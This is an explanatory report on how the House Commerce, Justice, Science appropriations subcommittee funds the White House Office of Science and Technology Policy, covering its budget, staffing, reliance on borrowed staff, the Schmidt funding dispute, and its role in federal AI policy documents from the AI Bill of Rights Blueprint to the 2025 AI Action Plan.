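# How the House Commerce, Justice, Science Subcommittee Funds the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Oversees Its AI Work

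## What OSTP is and how Congress pays for it

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small office in the Executive Office of the President, the group of agencies that work directly for the US President. It advises the President on science and technology and coordinates policy on both across the federal government. Under Presidents Biden and Trump, its staff helped write federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI), including the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Michael Kratsios has directed the office since March 2025.

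Congress funds OSTP through the annual Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which also pays for the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and several smaller agencies. The House Appropriations Committee's CJS Subcommittee drafts the House version. Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Grace Meng of New York is the ranking member, meaning its senior Democrat. Every fiscal year (1 October to 30 September), OSTP needs a new appropriation, which is legal authority to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. The yearly appropriation gives the subcommittee's members a regular chance to influence what the office does about AI. How much influence they have depends on the terms of OSTP's funding and on which of the committee's words are legally binding.

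### The office Congress created in 1976

Presidents had science advisers long before OSTP existed, but they could dispense with them, and Richard Nixon abolished an earlier White House science office in 1973. Congress wrote the function into law with the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*, enacted on 11 May. *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023), a study for Congress's nonpartisan research service, describes the purpose as providing a permanent source of advice and policy coordination inside the White House.

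The Act gives OSTP a broad role. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing with Kratsios, quotes the statute's description of OSTP as a "source of scientific and technological analysis and judgment for the President" on major federal policies, plans and programs. The director is to advise on the scientific and technical side of issues that need attention at the highest level of government. That wording does not mention AI, but it covers AI because AI is a technology. A President can move OSTP's staff from pandemics to quantum computing to AI without asking Congress for a new mandate.

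By statute, the office has a director and up to four associate directors, all of whom need Senate confirmation, according to the American Institute of Physics profile *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. OSTP also helps develop budgets and priorities for the science agencies, so it influences spending far larger than its own budget.

The OSTP director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). President Clinton established the NSTC by executive order in 1993, and its committees bring federal agencies together to coordinate their science and technology policy. PCAST consists of advisers from outside government. Much of OSTP's work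 on AI therefore consists of convening, drafting and persuading, while other agencies carry out the results with their own budgets.

### One appropriation, step by step

The 1976 Act created OSTP but did not fund it. Its *Authorization of appropriations* section in the U.S. Code only allowed Congress to appropriate certain sums, starting with $750,000 for the fiscal year that ended in June 1976. In the House, the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology is OSTP's authorizing committee and writes the laws that set the office's duties, while the Appropriations Committee supplies the money. The committees do not have to act in a set order. The Science Committee scheduled Kratsios's testimony on the fiscal 2027 budget for 22 July 2026, ten weeks after the Appropriations Committee had approved its bill.

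An appropriation begins with the President's request, which for fiscal 2027 was $7.965 million for OSTP, the same amount Congress enacted for each of the previous two years. The House Appropriations Committee divides a spending total among its twelve subcommittees, and each must fit its bill within its share. The CJS share was $77.341 billion, according to the committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* (2026). The OSTP request is about one ten-thousandth of that.

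The CJS Subcommittee took up its draft on 30 April 2026 in a markup, a meeting where members debate, amend and vote on a text. The full committee held its own markup on 13 May and approved the bill by 32 votes to 28. At this stage, members can change both the bill and its accompanying report. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) lists a Rogers amendment that made technical changes to both, along with amendments from Meng and other Democrats.

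The close vote had little to do with OSTP. In *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, Smith (2026) attributes the party-line split to provisions in the Commerce and Justice parts of the bill, and adds that Democrats had also objected in subcommittee to the amount for NASA's science programs. On 15 May, Rogers reported the bill to the House as H.R. 8845, with House Report 119-652.

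The bill stalled before the next step, a vote of the whole House. It had not passed by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its own CJS text and explanatory statement. The Senate text was at an even earlier stage. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) carries a notice that it is a draft for the committee's use before markup, and Smith found no date for the markup.

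If both chambers' committees finish, their leaders negotiate a single text, which the House and Senate must each pass and the President must sign. A joint explanatory statement accompanies the text and sets out the negotiators' instructions to agencies. By custom, instructions in the earlier House and Senate reports also apply unless the joint statement overrides them.

Congress can fund OSTP through a different bill from the one the House committee reported, as it did for fiscal 2026. The House CJS bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-272* accompanied, was H.R. 5342. The Senate committee advanced its own version in July 2025 by 19 votes to 10, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. OSTP's appropriation came from a separate bill, H.R. 6938, which became Public Law 119-74. It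 combined the CJS bill with two others, and President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

When a fiscal year starts without a finished bill, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. One such law expires on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, as expecting another to last until February or March. The delay hardly affects how much OSTP gets, because the request, the House bill and the fiscal 2026 act all have the same figure. It matters more for any instructions about OSTP in the House committee's May report, because Congress has not yet passed a fiscal 2027 act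 to back them.

### The OSTP paragraph in H.R. 8845

OSTP's entire appropriation is one sentence at the start of Title III, the science title, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026). The sentence provides $7,965,000 for the office's "necessary expenses" in carrying out the purposes of the 1976 Act. These may include hiring passenger vehicles, renting conference rooms in the District of Columbia, and paying for services under section 3109 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which lets agencies hire experts and consultants temporarily. The only other dollar amount is a $5,000 cap on official receptions and similar hospitality.

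The sentence appropriating $7,965,000 to OSTP does not set aside any of the money specifically for AI or prohibit spending it on AI. It also sets no headcount, does not mention the NSTC or PCAST, and requires no report to Congress. The House Science Committee's briefing paper says Congress typically funds OSTP through a single account and generally does not allocate amounts to particular activities. The director could therefore assign half the staff to AI, or none, as long as the work served the purposes of the 1976 Act.

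The sentence also includes no phrase extending the money's availability, so OSTP would have to commit it within fiscal 2027. NASA's science account, directly below, would remain available until September 2028. With a one-year limit, OSTP has to return to the subcommittee every year, which gives members a chance to attach conditions even if they don't change the amount.

Other agencies in the CJS bill get more detailed spending direction than OSTP. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, H.R. 8845 sets aside $274,567,600 for research projects that the committee's report lists individually. NIST's AI spending is also identifiable in the administration's request, while OSTP's is not. The Science Committee's paper puts the fiscal 2027 request for NIST's AI activities at $73.0 million, including $27 million for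 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The center's share alone is more than three times OSTP's whole appropriation. A member of Congress who wants to raise or cut AI funding can change a specific figure for NIST, but OSTP's only figure covers everything the office does.

### Which words bind the office

Once the President signs an appropriations bill, its text is law. Agencies may spend the money only on the purposes Congress approved, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress provided. For OSTP, these rules enforce the total, the hospitality ceiling and the requirement to spend the money on the purposes of the 1976 Act, though that Act is so broad that the requirement excludes very little.

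The text also includes riders, which are equally binding. A rider forbids a use of funds or sets conditions on it, usually in a sentence that begins "None of the funds". Section 207 of H.R. 8845, for instance, would stop federal prisons from buying cable television. Section 208 would stop the Justice Department from starting an information technology program costing more than $100 million to develop until senior officials had certified to the appropriations committees that the program had proper management controls.

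A rider's opening words determine which funds it covers. Some riders in H.R. 8845 cover only funds in the same title, others cover the whole Act, and section 221, on the government's Foreign Influence Task Force, applies to money from "this Act or any other Act". Congress could use a one-sentence rider to prohibit a particular AI activity at OSTP without changing the office's funding of $7,965,000.

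Report language consists of the instructions that a committee writes in the report accompanying its bill, or that negotiators put in the joint explanatory statement. Neither chamber enacts these instructions as law. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned the Indian Health Service's decision to end a program for disabled children that it had funded from a general appropriation. The Supreme Court held that when Congress gives an agency a lump sum and the statute does not restrict its use, statements in committee reports about how to spend it create no legal requirement. OSTP's appropriation is this kind of lump sum.

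Congress can give a report legal force by writing it into the bill, and H.R. 8845 does so for several agencies. NASA would have to spend at least the amount listed for each science purpose in a table in the committee's report. The Justice Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration would have to follow a formal procedure under section 505 before departing from the report's figures for specific activities. The OSTP paragraph has no comparable clause, so if the House committee wrote in its report that OSTP should spend $1 million on AI standards, the office could lawfully spend the money on something else.

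Agencies usually comply with report language anyway, because the committee that wrote it will decide their funding again the next year. Compliance can be slow, though. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 instructed OSTP to repeal a 2022 memo on public access to federally funded research. A passage of the fiscal 2027 House report, which appears in the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), directs NSF to pause its own new access policies until OSTP repeals the memo. OSTP had evidently not finished the repeal about three months after the law took effect. The House committee nonetheless gave OSTP the full amount it requested.

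### The director's two posts

Kratsios is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST). Several, but not all, earlier directors held both positions. The President nominates the OSTP director, who must be confirmed by the Senate. The Senate confirmed Kratsios by 74 to 25 on 25 March 2025. The President appoints the APST without a Senate vote and can receive confidential advice from the person in that role.

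Holding both posts gives one person two different relations to Congress. In *White House Office of S&T Policy*, Evans (2025) describes the science adviser as having executive privilege, the protection that presidents claim for their internal deliberations, but also as responsible to Congress. As director, Kratsios can appear before a House committee to defend a budget and explain published policy. If a member asks what he told the President about AI before the policy came out, the administration can answer that he gave that advice as APST and that it is confidential. Outsiders would find it hard to check which role he was acting in, since he may work on the same AI document in both.

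The funding is divided in a similar way. The APST belongs to the White House Office, the President's immediate staff, which Congress funds through a separate annual bill for Financial Services and General Government. A different House subcommittee drafts that bill. The fiscal 2027 text, the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for financial services and general government* (2026), lists David Joyce, an Ohio Republican, as its sponsor. The CJS Subcommittee therefore writes the account that supports OSTP, but the ordinary accounts in its bill give it no say over the White House Office.

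A cut to OSTP's appropriation would leave the director less money for staff, travel and consultants, but it would not abolish the APST post or stop the President from taking advice on AI from the APST or anyone else on the White House staff. An ordinary CJS rider would not do so either, because a ban on using funds from "this Act" does not cover money from the Financial Services bill. The broader wording in section 221 could cover that money, but the CJS Subcommittee would then be restricting another subcommittee's account, and it would need the agreement of the full committee, both chambers and the President.

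Two Congressional Research Service publications differ on who manages the NSTC. The 2026 overview names the OSTP director, while an older history names the APST. The difference has no practical effect while Kratsios holds both posts. If a President gave the posts to two people, the official coordinating AI policy across the agencies might be the APST, whom the Senate does not confirm and whose office the CJS bill does not fund.

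## What the budget and staffing records show

Congress set OSTP's current funding level, $7.965 million, in the fiscal 2023 appropriations act, matching President Biden's request. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) puts the increase over fiscal 2022 at 19.7 percent. The current level is 44 percent higher than the fiscal 2020 level of $5.544 million.

The table below shows the office's funding and the staff it pays for, measured in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is the hours that one full-time employee works in a year. The funding amounts up to fiscal 2023 come from Blevins. The 2024 request and the staffing for 2022 to 2024 come from Blevins and Roan, and the later figures come from the House Science Committee. A dash marks a figure that none of these sources lists.

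| Fiscal year | President's request | Enacted | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.544 million | $5.000 million | — |
| 2022 | $5.544 million | $6.652 million | 26 |
| 2023 | $7.965 million | $7.965 million | 42 (estimate) |
| 2024 | just under $8 million | — | 42 (request) |
| 2025 | — | $7.965 million | 24 |
| 2026 | — | $7.965 million | 33 (estimate) |
| 2027 | $7.965 million | pending; House bill has $7.965 million | 33 (request) |

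The administration's fiscal 2027 request kept OSTP's funding flat, which was generous by the standards of that year's budget. The administration requested $22.8 billion for OSTP, NASA and NSF together, 31.3 percent below the fiscal 2026 level according to the Congressional Research Service, and proposed cutting NSF by more than half. OSTP helps the White House draw up these requests.

Inflation still reduces what a flat appropriation can buy. If prices rose 3 percent a year, $7.965 million in fiscal 2027 would buy about 11 percent less than in fiscal 2023, a loss of nearly $900,000. Blevins found that OSTP's funding peaked in fiscal 1993 at $10.6 million in 2021 dollars, so even after the 2023 increase, the office's funding was more than a quarter below its peak in real terms. Part of that gap exists because the Department of Energy took over funding PCAST in fiscal 2012.

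### Funding in December 2026

Fiscal 2027 began without a finished CJS act. The House cleared a stopgap that the Senate had already passed on 1 September, as Smith reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The stopgap keeps OSTP at its fiscal 2026 rate of $7.965 million a year from 1 October to 11 December, which comes to about $1.6 million for the 72 days.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its CJS bill on 12 November, along with four others. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the whole bill and lists OSTP among the agencies the bill would fund. The House total is about $3.7 billion lower. That gap is more than 460 times OSTP's budget, so the negotiators' main disagreements over money concern other parts of the bill.

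Negotiators also have to settle the conditions on the money. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes both the funding levels and the protective language as unsettled. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which wrote it, is an advocacy group that wants stronger protection for research agencies.

### What the appropriation buys

OSTP spends most of its appropriation on employees. The White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), a chapter of the President's budget, divides the fiscal 2027 request into about $5 million for salaries, $2 million for benefits and $1 million for outside services. The full $7.965 million works out to about $241,000 for each of 33 full-time equivalents (FTE). Salaries and benefits alone come to roughly $212,000 per FTE, though this is approximate because the budget rounds to whole millions. At that rate, a $1 million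 cut would eliminate four or five positions if it fell entirely on staff.

Blevins notes that the enacted legislation does not specify staffing levels, so the Science Committee's paper overstates Congress's part when it describes FTE as the number of staff Congress has authorized OSTP to support. The figures for current and future years are the administration's estimates, and they can be too high. The administration expected 33 FTE for fiscal 2022, but a later budget reported 26. OSTP had 24 FTE in fiscal 2025 and would have to grow by more than a third to reach the 33 it estimated for fiscal 2026.

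The White House budget shows that OSTP also let about $1 million expire uncommitted in fiscal 2025, rounded to the nearest million. In that year, at least, the size of the appropriation did not keep the payroll small. Slow hiring is a likely reason for the leftover money, since a new administration took office in January 2025 and the Senate did not confirm Kratsios until late March.

Other offices in the Executive Office of the President have far larger payrolls. In fiscal 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, had 500 full-time equivalents (FTE) paid from its own funds. The US Trade Representative's office, which the CJS bill also funds, had 203.

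### Borrowed staff

Usually, most of the people who work at OSTP are not on its payroll. Other federal agencies temporarily lend it detailees, who keep their permanent jobs and pay. Their home agencies typically cover that pay. Universities, state governments and certain nonprofits lend people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), and OSTP, the lender or both may cover the cost. OSTP also takes fellows, mostly scientists and engineers with recent doctorates, who generally stay for a year. Scientific societies and foundations often pay their salaries.

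OSTP gave the Congressional Research Service a full breakdown of its staff as of 14 February 2020, during the first Trump administration. The office had 71 people: 25 political and career employees, 3 consultants, 34 detailees, 4 Intergovernmental Personnel Act appointees and 5 fellows. The detailees, appointees under the Act and fellows were borrowed staff, and together they made up about 60 percent of the total.

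The office was much larger under President Biden. An OSTP staff list dated 20 October 2022 had 136 names, while the budget reported 26 FTE for the fiscal year that had ended three weeks earlier. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because someone who joined in July would add only a fraction of an FTE. Even so, they suggest that about four in five people at OSTP were paid from outside its budget. Blevins and Roan judged that the office relied on borrowed staff to a similar degree as under earlier administrations. Such staff made up about two-thirds of the office under Presidents Clinton and Obama.

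As of July 2023, OSTP had not published a breakdown of its Biden-era staff by category, although it had typically supplied one on request under earlier presidents. The 2027 budget does not provide one for Kratsios's office either, because it counts only staff paid from OSTP's appropriation.

OSTP also gets help from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, an outside research center funded by NSF. The institute has about 40 full-time employees, and OSTP is its main customer. The institute's funding in fiscal 2022 was $4.74 million, equal to 71 percent of OSTP's appropriation that year. The CJS bill also funds NSF, so the subcommittee supports OSTP's work through a second account.

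The subcommittee has similar indirect influence over some of the detailees. It could use its bill or report to encourage or discourage details from NSF, NASA or the Commerce Department's agencies, all of which it funds. Other subcommittees fund the detailees from the Energy and Defense Departments.

### The Schmidt dispute

In 2022 OSTP's use of outside-funded staff became a public controversy. Politico reported in March that Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, had given money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, to support the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials. According to Blevins and Roan's account of the reporting, at least two of them had worked at OSTP as IPA appointees from the federation, including the chief of staff for six weeks.

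The arrangement depended on who can lend staff under the IPA rules. A commercial company cannot, but an eligible nonprofit can, even if private donors give it money. Blevins and Roan suggest that Congress consider whether the current rules are adequate for such cases.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued that the payments created a significant conflict of interest because the staff might shape policy in fields where Schmidt had investments. AI was among the concerns. In a later Politico article, a Brookings Institution fellow accused Schmidt of trying to influence AI policy.

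Press accounts and a whistleblower complaint alleged that OSTP's own lawyers had warned of potential conflicts over the course of a year, and that Eric Lander, then the director, had bullied them as a result. Lander had resigned in February 2022, before the Politico report. News coverage mostly attributed his resignation to violations of the administration's workplace conduct rules.

Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, denied exerting undue influence. It said it was one of more than 20 contributors to the federation's fund for placing experts in government, and it called OSTP "chronically underfunded". It also cited the 1976 Act, which requires the director to use the services and personnel of outside organizations, with their consent, "to the fullest extent possible".

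Under the 1976 Act, OSTP has a good answer to the charge that it had no authority to use outside staff, but the conflict-of-interest charge remains, because a lawful appointee can still work on matters that affect a donor's investments. However, Blevins and Roan do not identify any OSTP decision that the money changed. The episode shows more about how private money can reach OSTP without a vote in Congress than about what a donor gets in return.

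### A small core or a larger payroll

The argument for borrowing staff is that specialists who come for a year or two bring current technical knowledge and contacts in the agencies that will carry out a policy. Both are useful in a field that changes as fast as AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in January 2022 that the IPA program helped agencies fill gaps in highly technical skills, but its review covered the whole government and did not examine OSTP specifically.

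Borrowing staff also keeps OSTP's budget low by leaving their cost in other budgets. OSTP had 43 borrowed staff in February 2020. Hiring that many people at the average pay and benefits in the 2027 request would require about $9 million more, which exceeds OSTP's entire appropriation. A subcommittee member who looks only at the OSTP line therefore sees less than half the cost of an office that size.

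Advocates of a larger permanent staff are more worried about continuity. Career employees can stay through a change of president, remember what earlier officials tried and help new appointees start work faster. These advocates point to OMB, which relies on expert career staff, though Congress has given OMB much broader duties than it has given OSTP.

Replacing IPA appointees with more detailees would reduce the risk of private influence, but detailees may favor their home agencies when OSTP is settling priorities among agencies. Agencies may also be unwilling to lend their senior people.

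Because OSTP relies on staff borrowed from other agencies, Congress has less control over it through budget cuts. If the subcommittee repeated the 32 percent cut that Congress made in fiscal 2012, OSTP might lose about 11 of its 33 FTE, but the cut would not by itself remove any detailees whose home agencies pay their salaries. The director could keep AI work going by assigning it to detailees and reducing work on other subjects.

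### AI's share of the money

OSTP's single account does not show how much the office spends on AI. The staff numbers are little help in estimating it, because the budget does not divide the 33 full-time equivalents (FTE) by subject.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 provides for a National AI Initiative Office, housed in OSTP, to coordinate AI research across the government. As of 2023 the office had no budget of its own, and under the law, participating agencies were expected to contribute. A federal advisory committee reported in May 2023 that, for most of its existence, the office had run on three full-time equivalents (FTE) of detailees, who are staff on loan from other agencies, with nine advisers in total. The committee recommended at least six FTE, filled by permanent staff. Since home agencies typically pay detailees, the OSTP unit with the clearest AI mandate may have cost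 the OSTP account very little.

To make these costs visible, Congress required the OSTP director, in the 2020 Act, to send it a yearly estimate of the AI office's funding needs and a summary of what each agency will contribute. Blevins and Roan found no such estimate in the material accompanying the fiscal 2023 budget, even though one of the documents stated that it met the office's reporting obligation. An estimate would have given appropriators a figure to question, though it would have covered only the AI office and not the time that the director and other OSTP staff spend on AI.

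NIST's budget request, by contrast, describes its AI spending in some detail. The $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation includes an increase of $16.053 million, about twice OSTP's appropriation. About $11 million of the increase would expand the center's evaluations of the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would support research and published evaluations of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The request would also add 34 positions for NIST's AI work, compared with a planned total staff of 33 at OSTP.

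The administration would cut NIST's total budget by 53.8 percent and reduce the agency's quantum and biotechnology work, while raising its AI spending from $56 million to $73 million.

The center tests AI models, which costs more than OSTP's work of writing policy about them. But the two budgets are connected, because the administration justifies the center's increase by citing the AI Action Plan, which OSTP's staff helped write.

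## What OSTP's AI policy documents show

OSTP's policy documents help show what the office does about AI, which its budget does not. Since 2020, Congress and two Presidents have given OSTP AI tasks through statutes and executive orders, and the office has published AI policies of its own. In most of these texts, OSTP proposes and coordinates, while other agencies hold the money and legal powers.

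### The 2020 Act and its AI office

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave OSTP standing duties on AI that a President cannot revoke. Congress passed it as part of the annual defense authorization act, and it became law on 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires the OSTP director to set up or designate a National AI Initiative Office, appoint its head and give it enough staff, who may include staff on loan from other agencies. The office supports the committees that the Act created, acts as a point of contact on federal AI activities and conducts public outreach, but it cannot give orders to other agencies.

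An interagency committee does the planning. The OSTP director co-chairs it, and the other co-chair changes each year and comes from Commerce, NSF or the Energy Department. The Act required the committee to write a strategic plan for AI by January 2023 and update it at least every three years. The committee must also propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year.

Within 90 days of each President's budget, it must send Congress a report on AI spending. The recipients include the Appropriations Committees of both chambers, so the members who fund OSTP are legally entitled to AI figures from across the government. The required breakdown covers five departments and NSF but not OSTP.

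OSTP opened the Initiative Office in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. In its announcement, the White House called the office the "central hub for Federal coordination and collaboration" in AI research and policymaking. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that Lynne Parker, then the deputy US chief technology officer, was the founding director.

It is unclear whether anyone still works at the office in December 2026. The U.S. Code (2024) still requires the office, and the initiative it serves does not expire until 1 January 2031. But in a January 2026 summary of OSTP's duties under the Act, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) credits OSTP as a whole with coordinating the initiative and mentions no separate unit. A current version of the yearly funding estimate required by the Act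 would help settle the question.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP announced in October 2021 that it would work on a bill of rights for AI, and published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year later, according to *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The Blueprint addressed the people who design, develop and use automated systems in government and business.

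Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, lists its five principles:

- Safe and effective systems
- Freedom from algorithmic discrimination
- Data privacy
- Notice and explanation, so that people know when a system is in use and why it reached a result
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback, so that people can turn to a person instead

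Some of the advice under these headings was specific. To prevent discrimination, for example, the Blueprint recommended assessing a system's fairness during design, using representative data, and guarding against data, such as postal codes, that can act as a proxy for race.

The Blueprint was a nonbinding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to the legal disclaimer on OSTP's *About this Document* page. Companies and federal agencies did not have to follow its principles, and nobody could sue over a violation of them.

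Part of the Blueprint gained force a year later, in October 2023, when President Biden ordered OMB to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI systems affect people's rights or safety. He told OMB to draw, where appropriate, on the Blueprint and on a NIST framework for managing AI risks. The practices included checking data quality, telling people when an agency was using AI, and giving them human review of adverse decisions. They applied only to the federal government's own AI, excluding national security systems, so their scope was much narrower than the Blueprint's.

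### Executive Order 14110

Biden's instruction to OMB was part of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies within the limits of existing law, and a later President can revoke it. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives OSTP a much smaller part than the leading role people often attribute to it.

The order made the OSTP director the sole lead on one task. Within 180 days, the director had to establish a framework encouraging companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and customers, because AI could make those materials easier to misuse. Companies did not have to take part, but the order told other agencies that fund life-sciences research to require their grant recipients to buy from companies that followed the framework.

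The table below gives examples of the tasks in the order and OSTP's part in each.

| Lead | Task | OSTP's part |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | Sole lead |
| OSTP and OMB | Priorities for recruiting AI specialists into government | Joint lead |
| OSTP and the national security adviser | Coordinated review of screening conditions on research grants | Joint lead |
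| OMB | Rules for agencies' own use of AI; council of agencies on AI use | Coordinates on the rules; vice chair of the council |
| Commerce | Reporting rules for AI developers; guidelines for testing models | No stated role |
| Homeland Security | Study of AI's potential to help create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Adviser |
| Energy | Tools and facilities for testing AI models | No stated role |
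| NSF | Pilot of a shared national resource for AI research | No stated role |
| Justice | Report on AI in the criminal justice system | Adviser |

Commerce received the order's strongest powers over companies. It was to use the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order named the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the OSTP director, as officials for Commerce to consult on that definition.

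Biden gave the job of coordinating the whole effort to a new White House AI Council under his Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy. The OSTP director was one of 28 other named members. The order's text does not show that OSTP was in charge. Executive orders do not list their drafters, however, so OSTP's staff may have done more to write this one than to carry it out.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House reported this to the House two months later in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended Biden's instructions to agencies, but it did not automatically undo what they had already done to follow them.

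### Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 to deal with those earlier actions. The order directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify what conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise two memos on agencies' use and purchase of AI, including the guidance that had drawn on the Blueprint.

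The same three officials (the APST, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser) had 180 days to write an AI action plan. The order does not mention OSTP or its director, although Kratsios later held both the director and APST posts. Because the order named the APST instead, work on the plan did not have to wait for the Senate to confirm Kratsios as director.

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists its authors as Kratsios; David Sacks, then the AI and crypto adviser; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. *America's AI Action Plan*, a Hyperdimensional post by someone who worked on the plan, describes months of research and writing with people across the government. The House Science Committee said that OSTP led the plan's development and would oversee its implementation.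 The committee's charter also reports more than 10,000 public comments.

The plan's three pillars cover faster AI innovation at home, the infrastructure that AI needs, such as data centers and power supply, and US leadership in AI diplomacy and security abroad. ExecutiveGov's *White House Issues AI Action Plan* reports that these contain more than 90 federal policy actions. In the copy of the text at AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online collection of AI laws and policies, OSTP is the sole named lead for three:

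- Asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, then working with agencies on a response
- Publishing a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending
- Bringing government and industry together on a way for DNA and RNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers

The second of these was not new, since the 2020 Act already required a strategic plan with regular updates from a committee that the OSTP director co-chairs. The third continues the work on DNA screening that Biden had assigned to OSTP, even though Trump revoked the order containing that assignment. The plan is stricter than Biden's order on one point, because it calls for enforcement mechanisms, while the order let grant recipients show compliance through a supplier's attestation.

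OSTP also shares the lead with Commerce and the National Security Council on exploring ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips, so officials can tell whether they have reached countries of concern. It has supporting roles in gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects, sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and helping startups and academics get computing power. The NSTC, which the OSTP director manages, has additional assignments on scientific data. Commerce has many more assignments, mainly through NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, including testing advanced models for national security risks.

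Like the Blueprint, the plan does not bind companies. The law firm Lowenstein notes that it is "not self-executing", meaning agencies have to act before its recommendations take effect. CSET calls the plan's main items proposals and says they use only the tools available to the federal government.

Trump issued three executive orders on the day of the plan's release, and OSTP has a part in each. One requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and OMB must consult the OSTP director, among other officials, when it writes the guidance. Under another, OSTP works with Commerce and the State Department on a program to promote exports of American AI technology. Under the third, OSTP works with Commerce and other agencies to identify large data center projects for federal financial support. The export and data center assignments depend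 on agencies that have the staff and funds to run such programs.

NSF's spending is the clearest evidence of early progress. According to the House Science Committee, by January 2026 NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely with AI, announced an operations center for the national AI research resource, and pledged $75 million to a project building open AI models for science. The chipmaker NVIDIA is adding $77 million to that project. NSF's $75 million is more than nine times OSTP's annual appropriation.

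OSTP's own strategic plan has moved more slowly. NSF asked the public for ideas in April 2025, before the Action Plan came out, and the committee still described the new version as a recommendation in January 2026. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may refer to this one. If the first plan under the 2020 Act had met its January 2023 deadline, the next would have been due by January 2026.

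### The Genesis Mission and OSTP's work in 2026

In 2026, much of OSTP's AI work concerned the use of AI in scientific research. Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led program to use AI in research, on 24 November 2025, according to the White House website's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it. ChinaTechNews.com's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that the agencies include NASA, NIST and the Departments of Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services.

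Kratsios has promoted the program to Congress as "the crown jewel of American AI for science", but the $5 billion, more than 600 times OSTP's annual appropriation, belongs to the agencies. As Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios said at the same hearing that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. Agencies may therefore have to meet some of the commitment by spending less on other research.

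OSTP set out its wider program that month in a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*. It proposes making federal research more flexible, supporting individual scientists, linking discoveries more closely to manufacturing and putting AI at the center of future research. The Atlantic Council judged in *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) that two recent White House documents could disrupt how federal money is divided among scientists, groups and projects. OSTP cannot make those changes alone, because NSF and the other research agencies award the grants.

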